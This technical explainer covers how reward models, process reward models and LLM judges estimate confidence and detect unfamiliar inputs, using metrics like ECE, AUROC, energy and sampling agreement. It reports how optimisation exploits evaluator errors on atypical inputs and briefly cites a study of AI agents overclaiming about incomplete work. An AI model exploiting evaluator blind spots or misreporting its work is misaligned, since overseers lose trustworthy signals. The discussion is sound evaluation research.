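# How learned evaluators estimate their own confidence and detect unfamiliar inputs

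## What a learned evaluator is and what it can be unsure about

A learned evaluator is a trained model that scores or judges something else, such as an answer, an action or a step in a chain of reasoning. Developers of large language models (LLMs) use learned evaluators where no program can check the result, such as when judging whether a reply is helpful. The verdict goes to a reasoning layer, which decides what to do with it. This layer can be a search procedure, a training loop, a stronger model or a person.

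Evaluators make mistakes, so the reasoning layer needs a way to identify which verdicts to distrust. A verdict can be unreliable because the case is hard or because the input is unlike anything in the evaluator's training data. These conditions need different measurements, and much confusion comes from using a signal that tracks one to detect the other.

### Reward models, process reward models and LLM judges

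Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, sort learned evaluators into three kinds. The oldest is the reward model, which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number r(x, y). It learns from comparisons: a person, or another model, looked at two responses to the same prompt and picked one. To get from picks to numbers, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It makes the probability that y beats y′ depend only on the difference between their scores:

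$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three gives 0.95. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) averaged over all pairs, where y⁺ is the response that the rater chose. A pair that the model ranks correctly by two points adds 0.13 to the sum being averaged, while a pair that it ranks wrongly by two points adds 2.13. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, points out that adding the same constant to every reward leaves this loss unchanged. A score of 3.3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another score.

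A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of a solution. People often read its normalised score as the probability that the language model, continuing from that step, will reach a correct final answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, measured this probability by having the language model complete each partial solution many times and counting the correct answers. Search procedures rely heavily on these scores. Beam search holds K partial solutions, extends each in M ways, scores all K × M results and keeps the best K, so an inflated early score can push a good line of reasoning out of the search. Park and colleagues also note that the probability of success depends on which language model continues the solution, and the process reward model does not receive that as input. Some of its error therefore comes from this missing information rather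 than from the text it scores.

An LLM judge is a language model instructed or further trained to evaluate outputs. It usually gives its verdict as text, and newer judges write out their reasoning first. According to *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), these reasoning judges are becoming more common because they are more accurate and easier to inspect, but LLM judges in general express more confidence than their accuracy supports.

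What counts as a correct verdict depends on the kind of evaluator. A reward model's verdict is compared with the rater's preference, a process reward model's with the eventual success rate, and a judge's with some reference label. Any confidence estimate inherits the weaknesses of that reference. For example, a reward model can correctly assign a 95% probability to raters preferring the longer answer, even though that answer may not be better.

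### Confidence and familiarity

Doubt about an input's label is different from doubt about where the input came from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a classifier that has only seen cats and dogs and is then shown an aeroplane. If the aeroplane happens to have whatever feature the classifier uses to tell dogs from cats, the classifier will answer "dog" with high confidence. The classifier is working as trained, since training gave it no reason to learn what a non-animal looks like.

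An evaluator's confidence is the estimated probability that its verdict is correct. Familiarity depends only on the input. An in-distribution input comes from the same population as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. An evaluator can have high or low confidence on either kind of input.

A familiar input with a sound verdict is the ordinary good case. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model trained on real conversations between people and chatbots. On response pairs from the benchmark RM-Bench, its accuracy rises with the gap between the two scores, and once the gap has to exceed 0.2, about half the pairs remain and the model picks the better response in 87% of them. (This assumes that the RM-Bench pairs resemble the training conversations closely enough to count as familiar.)

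The verdict can also be doubtful on familiar inputs. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined pairs in preference datasets on which human raters had disagreed, and sorted the causes into ten categories. Most of the disagreement came from causes such as underspecified requests or differences in style, rather than careless rating. These pairs belong to the same population that reward models train on. If a prompt leaves open whether the user wanted a short answer or a thorough one, familiarity with such prompts can't settle which response is better. Yet the team found that standard Bradley–Terry reward models and LLM judges fail to reflect the disagreement among raters.

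An unfamiliar input can also get a good verdict. In reinforcement learning, the policy (the language model being trained) drifts towards new kinds of answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compares one calibrated judge with an answer key on all 25,600 answers from such a run. The judge had seen none of them during calibration, yet its average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps. The test was limited to one small policy over 100 steps, but it shows that a new kind of input does not by itself make a verdict wrong.

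A learned evaluator is dangerous when it gives a confident but wrong verdict on an unfamiliar input. Park and colleagues compared a strong process reward model's scores with measured success rates on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems that resembles the model's training data, and on recent problems from the AIME, a harder American competition. For solutions by the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, the average gap between score and success rate was 0.098 on MATH500 and 0.355 on the AIME, and nearly all of the error on the AIME was overestimation.

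Difficulty and unfamiliarity changed together in that comparison, because the same language model solves about 80% of MATH500 problems in a single attempt but only about 9% of the AIME problems. A process reward model that kept giving scores suited to MATH problems would produce the kind of gap seen there. The experiment shows that the scores become unreliable on the new problems, but not how much of that is due to unfamiliarity.

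A classifier's uncertainty about which label applies can be a poor signal that an input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues took image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and picked out ordinary ImageNet photographs to which several labels apply. The classifiers were rightly unsure about these. When the researchers compared them with images from classes the classifiers had never seen, the unseen-class image received the higher uncertainty only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The classifiers were also as certain about pictures of striped textures, which they had never trained on, as about normal photographs. Evaluators are a different kind of model, so the percentages need not carry over, but the reasoning still applies because a reward model's training loss also contains no term for whether an input is unfamiliar.

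Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unfamiliar input. In covariate shift, the input looks different but the right label stays the same, as when a photograph is redrawn as a cartoon. In semantic shift, none of the known labels fits. For an evaluator, the nearest equivalents might be a good answer in unusual formatting and an answer whose quality depends on something that never varied in the training comparisons. Both are out of distribution (OOD), but it would be better for the evaluator to handle the reformatted answer than to flag it, which is a reason not to treat every OOD flag as a verdict of "wrong".

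### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians also classify uncertainty by whether more data would reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the standard definitions. Aleatoric uncertainty is the irreducible part, which lies in the case itself, and epistemic uncertainty is the reducible part, which comes from not knowing which model is right. A weather forecaster who is quite certain that the chance of rain is 50% still has aleatoric uncertainty about whether it will rain. If her best guess is 20% but she has very few observations, she also has epistemic uncertainty about whether 20% is the right figure.

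For a preference verdict the two add up exactly. Let Y be 1 if the rater prefers the first response and 0 otherwise, and let θ range over the reward models that remain plausible after training. Then, as *RewardUQ* sets out,

$$\mathrm{Var}[Y] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big(\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid \theta]\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

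Suppose two reward models remain and are equally plausible. If both give the first response a 0.5 probability of winning, they both predict that raters would split evenly. The total variance is 0.25, and all of it is aleatoric. If one model gives a probability of 1 and the other gives 0, the average is still 0.5 and the total variance is still 0.25, but all of it is epistemic, and a few more well-chosen labels would show which model to discard. If an evaluator reports only 0.5, the reasoning layer can't tell these cases apart, even though more labels would help only in the second.

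The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the rater's choice is random but the underlying reward is a fixed number. *RewardUQ* concludes that uncertainty about the reward is therefore entirely epistemic. Some other researchers treat the reward as noisy too, which pulls the predicted probabilities towards 0.5 and makes part of the uncertainty aleatoric. The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty therefore depends on the statistical model as well as on the world.

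The terms are also widely used without fully settled definitions. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a case like the one above, with two surviving models that flatly contradict each other. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if measured by how much the models disagree, but close to zero if measured by how many models remain plausible, since only two are left. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two words for many more than two concepts.

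Epistemic uncertainty is different from unfamiliarity, though both have to do with missing data. Li and colleagues argue that if a classifier had endless in-distribution data, only one plausible setting of its parameters would remain. Its epistemic uncertainty would then be zero on every input, even those unlike anything in its training data, which would still be unfamiliar. In practice, training data are finite and the two often rise together, though not always. This is why the disagreement methods can detect unfamiliar inputs at all.

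### Measuring a signal

A confidence signal can be good in two largely independent ways. Its value can match the probability that the verdict is correct, and it can be higher on correct verdicts than on wrong ones.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the observed share of correct verdicts. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts n verdicts into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between each bin's accuracy and its mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

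$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

In a hypothetical set of 100 verdicts, the evaluator assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 60 of them, and 75% of those are correct. It assigns 0.6 to the other 40, and 60% of those are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × |0.75 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.09.

If we replace every confidence with 0.69, the evaluator's overall accuracy (45 + 24 correct out of 100), all verdicts fall into one bin where accuracy and confidence agree, so the ECE is exactly 0. The evaluator is now perfectly calibrated, but its confidence no longer distinguishes one case from another. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, calls a modification of this sort absurd, and Park and colleagues warn that bin-based metrics can reward it.

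AUROC catches the trick. The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) offers a simpler reading: draw one correct and one incorrect prediction at random, bet that the correct one carries the higher confidence, and AUROC is how often the bet wins. With ties counting as half, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) writes it as

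$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(C^+ > C^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(C^+ = C^-)$$

where C⁺ and C⁻ are the confidences of a random correct and a random wrong verdict. Under a constant confidence every draw is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5, pure chance. The original confidences do a little better, at 0.58. AUROC has a blind spot of its own, because it looks only at order: halve every confidence and it does not move.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, which, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains, means that only confidences equal to the true frequencies minimise it. Even a perfectly calibrated evaluator does not normally score zero, because a verdict with a 60% chance of being correct will sometimes be wrong.

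| Confidence on the same 100 verdicts | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on 60 verdicts, 0.6 on 40 | 0.09 | 0.2220 | 0.58 |
| 0.69 on all 100 | 0 | 0.2139 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 on 60 verdicts, 0.6 on 40 | 0 | 0.2085 | 0.58 |

The constant gets a better Brier score than the original, even though it is useless for finding errors, because the original's overconfidence hurts its score more than the little information it carries helps. Recalibration, which here means correcting 0.9 to 0.75, gives the best Brier score of the three and leaves AUROC unchanged.

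This also happens in practice. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) reports calibration methods that divide a model's raw scores by a large constant, mostly between 5 and 10, before turning them into probabilities. The division lowered every confidence and reduced ECE, but it did not help separate right answers from wrong ones.

If the reasoning layer only keeps the best of several candidates, the evaluator only has to rank them correctly. The scores themselves must be accurate if the layer uses them to decide how many more attempts to make, or whether the risk of a wrong verdict justifies a human check.

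Researchers also use AUROC to measure how well a detector separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, with an OOD score in place of confidence and unfamiliar inputs as the positive cases. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 on this task may still not help identify which verdicts are wrong. The AUROC also depends on which unfamiliar inputs are in the test, since random text is much easier to detect than a slightly unusual essay.

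### Why selection leads away from the training data

Unfamiliarity is an important issue because the reasoning layer usually selects inputs for their high scores rather than drawing them at random from the training population.

The simplest way to select outputs with an evaluator is best-of-N, which generates N candidates and keeps the one the evaluator scores highest. If each score is true quality plus error, and the two vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, then a high score is, on average, half quality and half error. The winner's score is about 1.1 points too high with 10 candidates and about 2.3 points too high with 1,000, even though the evaluator is unbiased on a random candidate.

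So far that is only disappointing, since true quality also rises with N. The problem is more serious when errors are larger on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose one candidate in a hundred is of an unfamiliar kind, with the same average quality as the rest but evaluator errors ten times as large. A batch of 10 will usually contain none of these, but a batch of 1,000 will contain about ten, and one of them will nearly always win because a very large error happens to raise its score. Its quality will be close to the average of all candidates, so most of the benefit of selection is lost.

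Gao, Schulman and Hilton described in 2022 how true performance first improves and then declines as optimisation against a reward model increases. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) cites their work and attributes the decline in best-of-N sampling to atypical responses that turn up as N grows. These responses fall outside the reward model's training distribution and score highly because of spurious correlations.

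Reinforcement learning applies the same pressure in a different way. Best-of-N searches more of the generator's output without changing the generator, whereas a training loop changes the generator until it normally produces high-scoring answers. This is why Zhang and Jia's survey advises developers to reassess an evaluator's reliability as the policy evolves. A calibration check done before training covers answers that the policy may no longer produce.

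### A toy evaluator

A reward model small enough to work out by hand makes it possible to compare the various signals on equal terms. Its embedding, the last vector of numbers that a network computes before its output, has just two entries, z₁ and z₂. Over the training responses both are centred at zero and uncorrelated, with variances of 2 and 0.125, so z₁ typically strays about 1.4 from zero and z₂ only about 0.35. Training used 100 comparisons, each between two independently drawn responses, and produced the score

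$$r = z_1 + 1.1\,z_2$$

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between responses. The difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of a single draw, which here gives 4 along z₁ and 0.25 along z₂. Over the 100 comparisons, the squared differences sum to about 400 along z₁ and 25 along z₂. The data therefore provide sixteen times as much information about the weight on z₁ as about the weight on z₂, but this can't be seen from the score.

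Three candidates come up for evaluation:

| Candidate | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 3.0 |
| B | (0, 3) | 3.3 |
| C | (0, 30) | 33 |

A is a somewhat extreme response in a direction that the training data covered well. B is just as far from zero, but in a direction where the training responses hardly varied. It leads A by 0.3 only because the weight for that direction is 1.1. If the comparisons had produced a weight of 0.9, B would score 2.7 and lose to A. C's embedding points in the same direction as B's and is ten times as long, so it contains no new kind of evidence. Best-of-N would choose C by almost 30 points.

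## Confidence read from the evaluator's output probabilities

An evaluator computes several confidence signals on the way to its verdict, so they cost almost nothing to read. Suppose that it chooses among K labels, such as "first response better", "second response better" and "tie". Its last layer produces one number per label, the logits ℓ₁ to ℓ_K, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities that sum to 1:

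$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

The evaluator's outputs provide three signals of confidence. The maximum softmax probability is the largest probability given to any label. The entropy H is highest when all labels are equally probable. The energy E is calculated from the logits instead of the probabilities.

$$p_{\max} = \max_k p_k, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k, \qquad E = -\log \sum_k e^{\ell_k}$$

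A confident verdict has a high p_max and a low H, and a familiar input should have a low E.

A reward model doesn't output labels, but comparing its scores for two responses gives a fourth signal, the score margin Δ = r(x, y) − r(x, y′). Applying a softmax to the two scores gives the first response a probability of σ(Δ), which is the Bradley–Terry formula again. A single score can't be converted to a probability this way, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra calibration step when a decision needs a probability. *WildReward* uses Platt scaling for this, which replaces σ(Δ) with σ(aΔ + b) and fits the constants a and b to labelled pairs.

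### Where the signals come from

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed maximum softmax probability as a simple test for both wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs. The probability itself was misleading, but it ranked inputs usefully. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, yet real digits usually scored higher, so the probability separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90. The test did much worse on inputs that were only slightly unfamiliar. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, the AUROC was 0.80 for detecting tweets and 0.61 for detecting weblogs, which read more like newspapers.

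With two labels, entropy ranks cases exactly as p_max does. With three, the rankings can differ. For example, the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same maximum, but the second set has higher entropy. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score closely related to entropy and found that its results tracked those of p_max.

Energy uses information that the softmax discards. Logits of (2, 0) and (12, 10) both give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, but their energies are −2.1 and −12.1. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, gave an image classifier a familiar photograph and a picture of a house number, a kind of image it had never trained on. Its confidence was 1.0 and 0.99 respectively, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar ones, using energy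 instead of softmax confidence cut the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted from 51% to 33%. AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, compared detectors on five image models and found average AUROCs of 0.79 for maximum softmax probability, 0.81 for energy and 0.81 for the largest logit alone.

Another problem with using energy on a reward model is that the Bradley–Terry loss stays the same when a constant is added to both scores, while the energy shifts by that constant. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, and their image results fit this, but the loss does not guarantee it.

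### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

In the toy evaluator, all four signals favour the least familiar candidate:

| Preference | Margin | Probability | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.68 | −3.9 |
| C over A | 30 | 1 − 10⁻¹³ | almost 0 | −33.0 |

The evaluator is nearly undecided between B and A, since its entropy is close to 0.69, the maximum for two labels. It is practically certain that C beats A, but only because C is B scaled up tenfold and the softmax turns a larger gap into more certainty. No step in this calculation compares the embedding with the training data. Energy has the same problem. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives a bound that places −E between the largest logit and that logit plus log K, so whatever inflates the largest logit also makes the input look more familiar.

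Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a general version of this. A ReLU network is built from units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. For almost every input x, there is a class k for which

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} p_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

This happens because a ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If we keep scaling x up, it eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on each logit changes at a constant rate, so the fastest-growing logit's lead over the others increases without limit. The theorem requires that no region give two classes identical weights, which Hein and colleagues expect to hold for any normally trained network.

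Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant, slows this growth but doesn't stop it. Refusing to answer below a confidence threshold doesn't help either, because confidence on these inputs is above the threshold. The problem comes from the architecture. Hein and colleagues also proved that networks built from radial basis functions, whose units respond more weakly the further an input is from the training points, give each of the K classes a probability close to 1/K far from the data.

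The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values and text are bounded, and most language models also rescale their activations before the last layer. The theorem therefore shows that the softmax doesn't prevent an LLM judge from becoming certain about unfamiliar inputs, but not that the judge must become certain.

An unfamiliar input can also produce an ordinary output. Yang and colleagues point out that a logit depends only on the part of the embedding that lies along the classifier's weights. The toy evaluator would give a response with embedding (14, −10) a score of 14 − 11 = 3.0, the same as A, although the embedding's second entry is 28 standard deviations from the training average. No formula applied to the score can therefore distinguish that response from A.

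### What a margin near zero leaves open

B leads A by 0.3, which looks like a near tie. A leads another response, with embedding (2.7, 0), by the same 0.3, so the evaluator reports a probability of 0.57 for both comparisons. A and this other response differ only along z₁, where the training data fixed the weight well, so it is reasonable to believe that raters would split about 57 to 43. But B's lead over A depends on the poorly measured weight on z₂.

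In the variance formula from *RewardUQ*, epistemic uncertainty is the variation across plausible reward models. A single trained model can't reveal this variation, so its σ(Δ) covers only the aleatoric part of the uncertainty.

Reward models do not even identify true ties reliably. Zhang and colleagues tested five combinations of Bradley–Terry model and dataset on pairs that most raters had called a tie. The models gave their preferred response an average probability between 0.58 and 0.76, only 0.08 to 0.13 lower than on pairs where raters agreed on a winner. A reward model trained to predict a distribution of rewards was better than standard ones at separating disagreement from agreement, with an AUROC 0.16 higher. This suggests that reward models need a separate output for the information missing from the preference probability.

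If raters can't answer "tie", they have to pick a response even when they have no preference. The dataset then records an indifferent rater's choice in the same way as a firm opinion. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) assumes that indifferent raters pick at random. Under that assumption, a reward model trained on the forced choices misjudges how strong preferences are.

### Verdict tokens that are almost always certain

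An LLM judge writes its verdict as text, but the model still assigns a probability to each token, or unit of text, that it could write next. For a yes-or-no verdict, Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, add up the probabilities q(v) of all tokens that spell "yes" and divide by the total for "yes" and "no":

$$p(\mathrm{YES}) = \frac{\sum_{v \in V_{\mathrm{YES}}} q(v)}{\sum_{v \in V_{\mathrm{YES}}} q(v) + \sum_{v \in V_{\mathrm{NO}}} q(v)}$$

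The verdict token's probability is often useless when the judge reasons first. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026), a study from the job-search company Indeed, measured it for judges that return their analysis and verdict in JSON, a structured text format. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, at least 99.4% of the verdict tokens had a probability above 0.999 on three public benchmarks. Recalibration can't do much with a signal that barely varies. On the open-weight Qwen3.5 judges, the token probability ranked errors worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.32 to 0.49. In four of six tests, wrong verdicts had a higher average log-probability than correct ones.

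Much of the uncertainty is gone before the judge reaches the verdict token. If c stands for the reasoning that the judge writes, the probability of a verdict v on input x is

$$P(v \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, P(v \mid c, x)$$

The verdict token's probability is conditional on the one piece of reasoning that the judge happened to write. Suppose a judge reasons its way to "correct" 70% of the time and to "incorrect" 30% of the time, and then states each conclusion with a probability of 0.999. Every run looks certain, even though the runs disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) captures this disagreement by sampling several lines of reasoning, adding up the probabilities for each verdict and taking the entropy of the result.

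*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes the same effect in models that answer questions about images. On 200 mathematical problems, the first answers had a meaningful spread of probabilities. After one more round of reasoning with the first answer still visible to the model, the probabilities moved close to 1. On another dataset, the model tended to be more confident the more often its reasoning mentioned the final answer, even when that answer was wrong.

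Pairwise verdicts can be just as overconfident. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports an experiment on 490 pairs. Among pairs where the judge's token probability for the first response averaged 0.98, that response won 61% of the time. The gap between probability and win rate, averaged over five bins, was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 when the judge wrote out a probability as text.

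Some developers can't read token probabilities. Qi and colleagues note that, as of March 2026, Anthropic's Claude models did not provide them, nor did OpenAI's reasoning models when reasoning was switched on.

### Confidence from the judge's reasoning

Qi and colleagues' alternative, also called VERDI, looks for contradictions between a judge's reasoning and its verdict. It applies to tasks in which the judge checks a text against a source document. The prompt tells the judge to list the individual claims, look for evidence for each one and mark it as verified, fabricated or not found, and then give an overall verdict. All of this takes a single call. A program or a small language model then computes three measures from the written analysis:

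- **Step-verdict alignment:** the share of intermediate conclusions that support the final verdict.
- **Claim-level margin:** the share of claims that fall on the majority side.
- **Evidence grounding:** the share of quoted text that really appears in the source, with longer quotes counting for more.

Suppose a judge marks three claims as verified and one as fabricated, but still answers "yes, all accurate". Alignment and margin are both 0.75, and the contradiction lowers the judge's confidence. However, a judge that correctly answered "no" with the same marks would have an alignment of only 0.25, even though one fabricated claim is enough to justify that answer.

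VERDI fits a logistic regression to labelled verdicts, using the three measures and four simpler features (the length of the analysis and how many hedging words, negations and quotes it contains). The table gives the AUROC for separating correct verdicts from wrong ones, first for the token probability and then for VERDI. SummEval tests whether news summaries match their articles, FEVER tests general claims against evidence, and SciFact does the same for scientific claims. A dash marks a missing measurement.

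| Judge | SummEval | FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.371 / 0.717 | 0.523 / 0.737 | 0.511 / 0.910 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | – / 0.755 | – / 0.662 | – / 0.798 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.373 / 0.681 | 0.494 / 0.699 | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.417 / 0.654 | 0.421 / 0.648 | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.325 / 0.637 | 0.479 / 0.560 | – |

The comparison slightly favors VERDI, because VERDI learns from labels and the token probability does not. Anyone with labels could see that the Qwen signal is inverted and reverse it. For Qwen3.5-27B on SummEval, that would give 0.675, better than VERDI's 0.637, though VERDI would still lead in the other five Qwen tests. The FEVER results for Qwen are also uncertain, with error margins of 0.13 to 0.19, so 0.560 is compatible with chance.

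VERDI can't catch a judge whose reasoning is consistent but wrong. On FEVER, 59% of errors had an alignment of at least 0.8, because the judge had misread the evidence and then reasoned correctly from its mistake. The fitted weights also depend on the task. Weights learned on Indeed's data gave an AUROC of 0.52 on SummEval. On Indeed's data, the four simple features alone did slightly better (0.843) than all seven (0.832). Within a familiar task, the method can still save work. With GPT-5.4-mini on three of Indeed's checks, flagging 18% to 23% of verdicts caught 71% to 88% of the errors.

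### When output probabilities are good enough

Output probabilities can work well on familiar tasks. Gulati and Wunder had three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solve mathematics problems and then judge their own answers. The AUROC of p(YES) was between 0.70 and 0.87. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reviewing the 5% of answers with the lowest p(YES) would catch 31% of the errors, about six times as many as reviewing a random 5% would. Both problem sets predate the models, which may have seen them in training, so this is a favourable test.

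Finding out whether a particular judge is in this position requires labelled verdicts. Even for one model, GPT-4.1-mini, the AUROC of the token probability ranged from 0.37 on SummEval to 0.995 on Indeed's grammar check. The labelled set also has to contain enough mistakes. Token probabilities beat VERDI by 0.91 to 0.81 on one of Indeed's checks, but the judge was right on 98.7% of the 476 cases, so that comparison depends on about six errors. The labelled verdicts should come from the same model, prompt and output format as the verdicts in use, because token probabilities may become uninformative if the judge starts writing its reasoning before its verdict.

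It also helps if the judge gives a probability for every label without writing any text first, as the commercial judge JEV does. However, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) found in *JEV-as-a-Judge* that JEV's AUROC for detecting its own errors fell from 0.84 to 0.76 when writing style favoured the wrong answer.

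## Confidence stated in words and agreement between repeated judgements

When a judge's token probabilities are unavailable or almost always near 1, a developer can still estimate its confidence from the text it writes. The developer can ask the judge to state its confidence as a number along with its verdict, or run the same judgement several times and count how often the verdicts match.

### How the two procedures work

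Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested both stated confidence and agreement between repeated judgements on 14 judges. They used JudgeBench, a set of 350 response pairs, each with one objectively correct response and one that is subtly wrong.

For stated confidence, they showed the judge an instruction and two outputs and, in a single call, asked for the better output, a confidence score from 0 to 100 and an explanation, in that order. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, to 0. The order of the fields may matter because a language model writes from left to right, so the score can't be based on the explanation unless the judge reasons before it replies.

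To measure agreement, they removed the confidence field from the prompt and called the judge ten times at a temperature of 0.7. They took the majority verdict as the answer and its share of the ten votes as the confidence. The temperature has to be above 0 because otherwise the judge would return nearly the same text every time.

Ten calls cost about ten times as much as one and still give a coarse number. With two candidates, the winning share can only be 0.5, 0.6 and so on up to 1. It is also noisy. If a judge prefers the first output in 70% of all possible runs, its share in a sample of ten has a standard deviation of 0.14, and it takes a hundred calls to bring that down to 0.05. (Probes, which read the judge's activations, were better calibrated than both procedures in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, at about a tenth of the compute.)

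Some judges favour whichever response comes first, and sending the same prompt ten times would repeat that preference. If the developer swaps the order of the responses in half of the calls, a judge that always picks the first one will split five to five, which reveals the bias.

### Why agreement measures stability

Repeated sampling can show that a judge's verdict varies between runs, which the probability of the verdict token doesn't show. But this variation is a property of the judge, and taking more samples only measures it more precisely.

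Suppose a judge always prefers the longer response, and the longer response is better in 70 of 100 pairs. However many times it is sampled on a pair, the judge picks the same response, regardless of the order in which the two are presented. Its confidence, measured by agreement, is therefore 1 on every pair, while its accuracy is 70%. This gives an ECE of 0.30 and, because the confidence is constant, an AUROC of 0.5.

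Some real judges come close to this. The table shows four of Tian and colleagues' results.

| Judge | Accuracy, single call | ECE, stated confidence | Accuracy, majority of ten | ECE, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 63% | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.18 | 64% | 0.35 |
| o3-mini | 74% | 0.16 | 76% | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 0.12 | 85% | 0.07 |

If GPT-4.1's repeated judgements had all agreed on every pair, its ECE would have been 0.37. Its measured ECE was 0.35, so the judgements probably all agreed on nearly every pair, including most of the pairs it got wrong.

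Stated confidence had the lower ECE for nine of the 14 judges. The five exceptions include DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller models distilled from it. These models reason at length before they answer, which may make repeated runs more likely to diverge. The results for the weakest judges are hard to interpret, because six of the 14 scored below the 50% that guessing would give on a two-way choice, and the paper doesn't explain why.

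Newer judges can be extremely consistent. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to decide whether AI agents had been honest about incomplete work, and ran it eight times on each of 774 cases. All eight verdicts matched in 91% of the cases. This shows that a rerun would rarely change the study's results, but not that the verdicts are correct, since a judge that misread the same cases every time would also be consistent.

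*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, compared several kinds of stability in nine frontier models used as judges. Repeating the prompt, adding a random string to it and swapping the order of opposing arguments changed only 2% to 9% of verdicts on average, depending on the judge. Ten turns of scripted objections, such as a claim that three independent reviewers disagreed, changed 25% to 71%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most stable judge under repetition, changing 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under the sustained objections. Judges were likely to find the test items uncertain, so the rates would probably be lower on ordinary cases.

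When arguing with the judge changed its verdict, however, the change was far more often away from the correct label than towards it. Arguing is therefore not a better test of correctness. A verdict that changes under pressure was weakly held, but it may still have been right.

Agreement between different models can also reflect a shared mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 of the most confident grading errors made by the commercial judge JEV. Three LLM judges graded the same cases, and 96% of their verdicts repeated JEV's wrong answer. If they had given those answers at their usual rate, about 50% would have matched.

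### How accurate the stated numbers are

Research on self-reported confidence started with question answering. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues asked language models whether an answer was true or false and used the probability of "true" as the confidence. In 2023 Katherine Tian and colleagues found that, for models trained on human feedback, written confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues, also in 2023, found the written numbers too high. Most fell between 80% and 100% and were multiples of five, according to the summary in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026). Asking for several guesses, each with its own probability, reduced the calibration error.

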